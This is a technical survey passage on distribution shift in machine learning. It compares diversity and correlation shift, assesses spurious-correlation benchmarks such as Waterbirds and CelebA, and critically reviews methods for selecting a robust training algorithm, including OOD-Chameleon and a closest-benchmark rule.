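$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

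In a hypothetical version of Waterbirds, the classes are equally common, and 95% of the training birds and 50% of the test birds are on their usual background. Both backgrounds occur in both sets, so $D_{\text{div}} = 0$. On each background, the class split changes from 95/5 in training to 50/50 in the test set, so $D_{\text{cor}} = 0.45$. If a third of the test photographs instead showed birds in a car park, with the rest divided as before, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 0.17 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ would fall to 0.37.

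For real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, then estimate both quantities from its features. The method needs labelled test data, so it is more useful for classifying benchmarks than for predicting a future shift. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift.

One benchmark study compared 16 algorithms on four datasets with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift. Most algorithms beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset. On the diversity-shift datasets, ERM averaged 70.5% accuracy, and only RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most during training, did better, at 71.1%. IRM reached 70.3% and GroupDRO 68.9%.

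Their ranking of the algorithms is less informative than these averages. It adds one to an algorithm's score for each dataset where it beats ERM and subtracts one for each where it does worse, so small and large differences can count equally. MMD, which matches the distribution of features across domains, ties for first place because it beats ERM by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets. But it does 4.3 points worse than ERM on wildlife photographs, so its average is lower.

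Ye and colleagues used test-domain data to choose settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA, so their correlation-shift results may not hold when such data is unavailable. DomainBed's results for IRM show that an advantage on Colored MNIST can disappear without it.

### When benchmarks disagree

Methods can rank differently even across benchmarks for spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues compared SubpopBench results obtained with attribute labels across datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do only somewhat better than others on CelebA, and worse on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

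This reversal is less robust than it looks. Without attribute labels, DFR was the best method on both datasets. NICO++ scores are also noisy, because some of its groups have few test photographs. Several methods scored exactly 33.3% or 25.0%, which is impossible with the usual 50 photographs per group. Both scores are possible in a group of 12, where one photograph would change the score by about 8 points.

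Bell and colleagues propose three tests of whether a benchmark measures how well methods deal with spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure:** ERM's accuracy should differ between groups.
- **Discriminative power:** methods should differ in worst-group accuracy.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks where the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty, which they measure with the statistic $K$.

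The table gives their scores for eight datasets. The scores for ERM failure and discriminative power are standard deviations in percentage points. The convergent validity score measures how quickly agreement between benchmarks falls as the difference between their values of $K$ grows. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Dataset | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
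|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals and plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. MultiNLI and the dataset of animals and plants fail only convergent validity. This failure is expected for animals and plants, because the attribute is the continent, which networks can barely detect.

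The case against MultiNLI is weaker. Its $K$ comes from BERT, while the image datasets' values come from ResNet-50, and Bell and colleagues say values from different networks are not comparable. CivilComments is the only other text dataset in the comparison, so MultiNLI's score must depend largely on comparisons with image datasets.

GroupDRO has the best average over all the benchmarks, but dropping the invalid ones changes the recommended method to resampling, which has the best average over the rest. Resampling then beats GroupDRO on six of nine test datasets, though only by 0.7 points on average over all nine. CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO all had high worst-group accuracy that varied relatively little between datasets, so choosing among these four matters less than avoiding a method that works on only one benchmark.

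### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still use these categories. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which studies models that add up the effects of single features and pairs of features, distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues and studies what happens when several occur together.

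One example of a spurious correlation is more extreme than Waterbirds. The training set contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, so each shape always appears in the same colour. There are no blue squares to reweight or oversample, and GroupDRO can't measure a loss on them. In Waterbirds, 5% of the photographs break the pattern, so a method's success there is weak evidence that it would work on this dataset, even though both have a spurious correlation.

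The ranking can also change when the rare groups are very small. DFR clearly beat GroupDRO on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, but usually did worse in Delzer and Bender's 2026 tests with eight images in each rare group.

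## Predicting the best algorithm from the dataset

An engineer can count the examples in each group before training. If these counts largely determine which algorithm performs best, the engineer could use past comparisons to predict the best algorithm for a new dataset. Jiang and Teney tested this idea with OOD-Chameleon ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution), a small neural network that recommends one of five algorithms. They published it in 2025 as a proof of concept.

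### A dataset of datasets

The selector needs many example datasets for which the best algorithm is known. Jiang and Teney made them by sampling from CelebA, whose portraits have labels for 40 attributes. One attribute serves as the class and another as the spurious attribute. They used four such pairs, including black hair paired with gender and open mouth paired with lipstick.

For each dataset they chose a size and the three degrees of shift, then solved for the four group sizes. Suppose the class is black hair, the attribute is gender, $n = 1{,}000$, $d_{\text{sc}} = 0.9$ and $d_{\text{ls}} = d_{\text{cs}} = 0.6$. The number of black-haired men is then

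$$\frac{1{,}000 \times (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 - 1)}{2} = 550.$$

The other groups are 350 women without black hair, 50 men without black hair and 50 women with black hair. The matching test set has 500 portraits, 125 from each group.

Four attribute pairs, three dataset sizes (200, 500 and 1,000) and 60 combinations of degrees of shift gave 720 datasets. Half of the combinations contained a single kind of shift and half contained all three. The selector was trained on a random four fifths of the datasets and tested on the rest, so the test datasets came from the same attribute pairs and sizes as the training datasets. A separate collection of 9,240 synthetic datasets also varied the number of input dimensions, from 2 to 100.

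Jiang and Teney then ran ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment on every dataset. In their main tests, they used each algorithm to train a linear classifier for 1,000 epochs on frozen features from ResNet-18 or CLIP.

### From test errors to a recommendation

An algorithm counts as suitable for a dataset if its worst-group error is within 5 percentage points of the lowest among the five algorithms. Suppose the errors are 62% for ERM, 48% for GroupDRO, 49% for oversampling, 53% for logit adjustment and 45% for undersampling. GroupDRO, oversampling and undersampling are then suitable, so the dataset's label, in the order listed, is $(0, 1, 1, 0, 1)$.

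The selector for image datasets has two layers and 100 hidden units. Its inputs are the size of the training set, the degrees of shift and the availability $r$ of the spurious attribute, plus the input dimension in the synthetic tests. Its outputs are five probabilities $p_m$, one per algorithm. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy between these probabilities and the suitability labels $s_m$,

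$$-\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left[s_m \log p_m + (1-s_m)\log(1-p_m)\right],$$

which treats each algorithm as a separate yes-or-no question. For a new dataset, the engineer computes the inputs and trains only the algorithm with the highest score.

Training the selector to accept several algorithms as correct for the same dataset worked much better than training a network to predict each algorithm's error, which Jiang and Teney also tried. With ResNet-18 features, the error-predicting network picked a suitable algorithm for 53.6% of the CelebA test datasets, compared with 75.0% for the selector. The algorithms it picked had an average worst-group error of 49.8%, the same as always using undersampling.

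The labels are still noisy for the smallest datasets. A dataset with 200 training portraits has only 25 test portraits per group, so each one changes a group's error by 4 points. Two portraits can change whether an algorithm counts as suitable. The threshold matters less. Moving it from 0.05 to other values between 0 and 0.10 raised worst-group error by at most 0.9 points, although 0.05 did best in all four tests. If Jiang and Teney chose 0.05 after seeing those results, the reported scores make the selector look slightly better than it is.

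### Results on CelebA

The table gives the average worst-group error on the CelebA test datasets. The oracle picks the algorithm with the lowest test error for each dataset.

| Choice of algorithm | ResNet-18 features | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 49.1% |
| Always GroupDRO | 52.5% | 45.7% |
| Always oversampling | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| Always logit adjustment | 53.1% | 41.4% |
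| Always undersampling | 49.8% | 41.6% |
| Selector | 47.7% | 39.1% |
| Oracle | 44.9% | 36.3% |

The selector beat the best fixed choice by 2.1 points on ResNet-18 and 2.3 on CLIP, closing a little over 40% of the gap to the oracle. No selector could close the whole gap, because the oracle also benefits from chance differences on small test sets.

The best fixed choice changes with the backbone. Logit adjustment came fourth on ResNet-18 and first on CLIP. But it beat undersampling on CLIP by only 0.2 points, so an engineer who always undersampled would have done almost as well.

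An earlier version of the paper used a different collection of CelebA datasets, on which undersampling was the best fixed choice for both backbones. The same kind of selector beat undersampling by only 0.4 points on ResNet-18 and 1.1 on CLIP. A variant that compared the algorithms in pairs beat it by 1.1 and 1.6 points. The benefit therefore depends on the datasets in the collection, and 2 points is at the upper end of the gains Jiang and Teney have found for CelebA.

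All the errors in the table are high. A classifier that guessed at random would have a true error of 50% in every group, but its measured error on the worst of four small test groups would usually be higher by chance, about 57% with these test sizes. ERM on ResNet-18 features did no better than that. The datasets are small, and some of the classes, such as "attractive" and "oval face", are hard to define.

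Better features helped more than a better choice of algorithm. Moving from ResNet-18 to CLIP reduced undersampling's error by 8.2 points, about four times the gain from the selector. In the earlier version, training all of ResNet-18 instead of only a linear classifier lowered the oracle's error from 40.4% to 32.3%.

### Transfer to other images and to text

Jiang and Teney also applied the selector trained on CelebA to datasets built from other image collections. They varied the correlation between digit and colour in Colored MNIST, and sampled pairs of objects and styles from Office-Home, such as pens and knives in paintings and clip art. The fixed choice in the table is the single algorithm that did best on the CelebA training datasets.

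| Test datasets | Backbone | Fixed choice | Selector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (180) | ResNet-18 | 25.1% | 23.5% | 21.1% |
| Colored MNIST (180) | CLIP | 16.0% | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| Office-Home (100) | ResNet-18 | 18.2% | 17.9% | 14.8% |
| Office-Home (100) | CLIP | 14.4% | 13.5% | 11.4% |

The selector had a lower worst-group error in all four cases, but the average gain was 0.8 points, less than half the gain on CelebA. Picking a suitable algorithm more often does not guarantee a much lower error. On Colored MNIST with CLIP, the selector's choice was suitable for 75.3% of datasets and the fixed choice for 63.3%, but their average errors differed by only 0.4 points.

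On 129 datasets of cats and dogs from MetaShift, the selector picked a suitable algorithm 80.6% of the time with ResNet-18 and 76.7% with CLIP. Its average worst-group errors were 39.0% and 27.2%. Jiang and Teney also trained a version to minimise the average error over the four groups instead of the worst-group error. On MetaShift, its error was 26.3% with ResNet-18 and 15.9% with CLIP, compared with 26.9% and 16.6% for the fixed choice.

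For text, they trained a new selector on 720 datasets built from CivilComments and tested it on unseen datasets from CivilComments and MultiNLI, using two versions of BERT. Averaged over the four combinations of text source and model, worst-group error was 62.7% for ERM, 48.9% for undersampling, 47.9% for the selector and 45.8% for the oracle. The relations between dataset and algorithm thus seem to carry over to some extent, but undersampling every time gave most of the improvement over ERM.

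The image selector also worked on datasets somewhat larger than those it was trained on. On CelebA datasets with 2,000 or 3,000 portraits, it picked a suitable algorithm 79% to 84% of the time, slightly more often than on the smaller datasets. If this held at much larger sizes, a laboratory could save compute by building a selector from small datasets and using it on large ones.

### The rules it learned

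To find out what drives the recommendations, Jiang and Teney trained small decision trees to imitate the selector. In words, the trees' main rules are:

- Undersample when the shift is severe and there is enough data.
- Use logit adjustment when the shift is severe and data are scarce.
- Use GroupDRO when the shift is large and data are ample.
- Use ERM or oversampling when the shift is mild.

Undersampling leaves few examples when the dataset is small and the shift is strong. If label and attribute agree in 95% of 200 examples, and the classes and attributes are balanced, each rare group has five examples. Undersampling would then leave 20 examples, while logit adjustment would keep all 200. With 1,000 examples, undersampling would leave 100. Under a mild shift, the groups are already nearly equal, so any correction can help only a little.

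The rules are less precise than they seem, because the first and third overlap and the relevant properties depend on the backbone. In trees trained directly on the CelebA results, the three properties that mattered most with ResNet-18 were dataset size, label shift and availability. With CLIP, the degree of spurious correlation replaced dataset size among the three.

Simplifying the selector can also remove its advantage over always undersampling. In the earlier version of the paper, always undersampling had a worst-group error of 43.1% on ResNet-18 features. The neural network selector did slightly better (42.7%), but a linear selector (44.8%) and one that copied the recommendations for the most similar known datasets (43.5%) did worse. Jiang and Teney take this as evidence that the network learned complex relations instead of memorising cases. Four rules of thumb may therefore not beat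 always undersampling either.

### What the rules recommend for Waterbirds

The spurious correlation in Waterbirds is severe, so the rule for mild shifts doesn't apply. The choice depends on whether 4,795 photographs are enough. Waterbirds is more than four times as large as any dataset the selector learned from. A dataset of 1,000 photographs with the same proportions would contain only 12 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. Both the total size and the number of waterbirds on land favour undersampling or GroupDRO over logit adjustment, but the rules don't determine which of the two to use.

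Idrissi and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice, although they suggest that the choice matters little. Group undersampling had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four candidates they tested on Waterbirds, but even ERM was within 4 points of it. ERM would therefore count as suitable under Jiang and Teney's threshold, despite the severe shift. Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method with group-labelled validation data and trained the whole network, either of which can change the ranking.

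The five candidates also do not include last-layer retraining (DFR), the best method on Waterbirds in SubpopBench. Undersampling with frozen features is closely related to DFR, since both fit a linear classifier to balanced data. But DFR first trains the backbone on the task, a step that was not part of the selector's main experiments.

### Fixed settings

The selector's training data compare algorithms under one choice of settings, and a different choice can change the ranking. In Idrissi and colleagues' study, for example, group oversampling depended on strong weight decay or early stopping far more than group undersampling did. A selector trained on results with those settings would therefore rate oversampling much higher than one trained on results without them.

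The main experiments may favour undersampling because ResNet-18 produces 512 features, which usually lets a linear classifier fit any labels on 200 or 500 examples. Long training then weakens the effect of example weights unless the L2 penalty is strong. Jiang and Teney used an L2 penalty but did not tune it separately for each algorithm and dataset.

They argue for choosing in advance because trial and error may be impossible when nobody has evaluation data from the shifted distribution. Without that data, an engineer can't tune settings for the shifted distribution either, so the relevant comparison is at standard settings. They also suggest that a later selector could treat each combination of algorithm and settings as a separate candidate.

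This defence is convincing for very small datasets. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 50 of them in each rare group, and the engineer sets aside a fifth for validation. An accuracy of 85% on the ten held-out examples of a rare group has a standard error of 11 points, which is far too large for choosing between similar algorithms. The defence is weaker for Waterbirds, whose validation set has far more examples of the rarest group. The selector needs attribute labels for the training data, or estimates of them, so an engineer with a large labelled dataset can often hold some back, train all five algorithms and compare them. If the features are frozen, this only requires fitting five linear classifiers.

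Jiang and Teney also tested whole-network training, with SubpopBench's default settings. The selector picked a suitable algorithm for 67.8% of datasets, and its worst-group error was 34.8%, compared with 32.3% for the oracle. The network that predicts errors directly had a slightly lower worst-group error here, at 34.5%. The comparison leaves out the five fixed choices, so it doesn't show whether either selector beats always undersampling when the whole network is trained.

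### Artificial shifts

The shifts come from changing the proportions of four known groups. The degrees of shift are defined only for two classes and two attribute values, which rules out datasets such as NICO++. The collection also contains no shifts to new hospitals, cameras or reviewers. Jiang and Teney call tests on real shifts, such as those in WILDS, a crucial next step.

Their descriptors also assume that the labelled attribute captures the whole spurious correlation, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it does not in standard benchmarks. Two datasets with the same counts and the same estimated availability could therefore need different algorithms, and the selector would recommend the same one for both.

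### Choosing the winner on the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose a simpler rule that covers every method in SubpopBench. The engineer computes $K$ for the new dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the closest value, and uses the method that did best on it. Unlike OOD-Chameleon, the rule requires training two models first.

They tested the rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as new. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and Dollar Street contains household objects photographed in different regions of the world. The table compares the rule's worst-group accuracy with that of always using GroupDRO, which did best on average over all benchmarks, and always using resampling, which did best on average over the valid ones.

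| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Accuracy of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | CheXpert | Class-balanced loss | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | Citybirds | Reweighting | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | Colored MNIST | LISA | 72.3% |
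| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.3% |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | | | 71.8% |

The closest-benchmark rule did best on five of the eight datasets, which Bell and colleagues see as support for it. One of the five is a tie with resampling, because the rule also selects resampling on NICO++. The other four wins are by 0.1 to 1.1 points, while the loss on MetaShift is 7.7 points. On average, resampling every time was therefore slightly better than following the rule.

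The rule has a practical problem, which the MetaShift result illustrates. With so few benchmarks, the closest one may not be close. MetaShift has a $K$ of 0.18, and the nearest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, has 0.80. NICO++ is almost equally far away on the other side, at −0.47. The dataset of animals and plants has a much closer value, 0.22, but Bell and colleagues excluded it as invalid.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, the rule had the advantage of a close benchmark, Citybirds, which has the same $K$. Even so, reweighting beat resampling by only 1.1 points. ERM's results on Waterbirds varied by much more than that between seeds in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

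We can't tell from these experiments whether OOD-Chameleon or the closest-benchmark rule is better, because the experiments used different candidate algorithms, datasets and tuning. In each case, however, one simple balancing method came close to the adaptive choice, undersampling for OOD-Chameleon and resampling for the closest-benchmark rule.

### Learned selectors on unfamiliar problems

A related task, choosing algorithms that search for the minimum of a function, gives reason for caution about whether such predictions transfer to new problems. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) predicted algorithms' performance from measured features of the function, training on 23 functions and testing on a 24th, with each function held out in turn. The $R^2$ score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was negative in all 36 conditions,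 with medians between −0.94 and −0.16. Adding transformed copies of the training problems did not make it positive.

*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a selector trained on one standard suite of functions did not transfer to another. Its developers attributed this to the low similarity between the two suites. The paper also describes other work in which learned optimisation methods failed on new kinds of problems while classical algorithms remained reliable. One group responded by training on more diverse problems.

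These results don't refute OOD-Chameleon, since minimising a function is a different task and the image selector did transfer between several image collections. But the same tool created most of the datasets in the transfer tests, with similar sizes and kinds of shift. Jiang and Teney conjecture only that a selector can generalise to related shifts within the range it was trained on. An engineer can partly check this by comparing a new dataset's size, degrees of shift and availability with those in the selector's training data, where the range of sizes excludes Waterbirds.

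Another response to the same problem is to change the data before choosing an algorithm, as Pan and colleagues do when they predict which mixture of groups to train on. They also cite a method that learns a separate weight for each training example by estimating its influence on the model. Results from that method also showed that exact group balance is suboptimal. Such methods could widen the list of candidates, since a selector could recommend a training mixture together with an algorithm.
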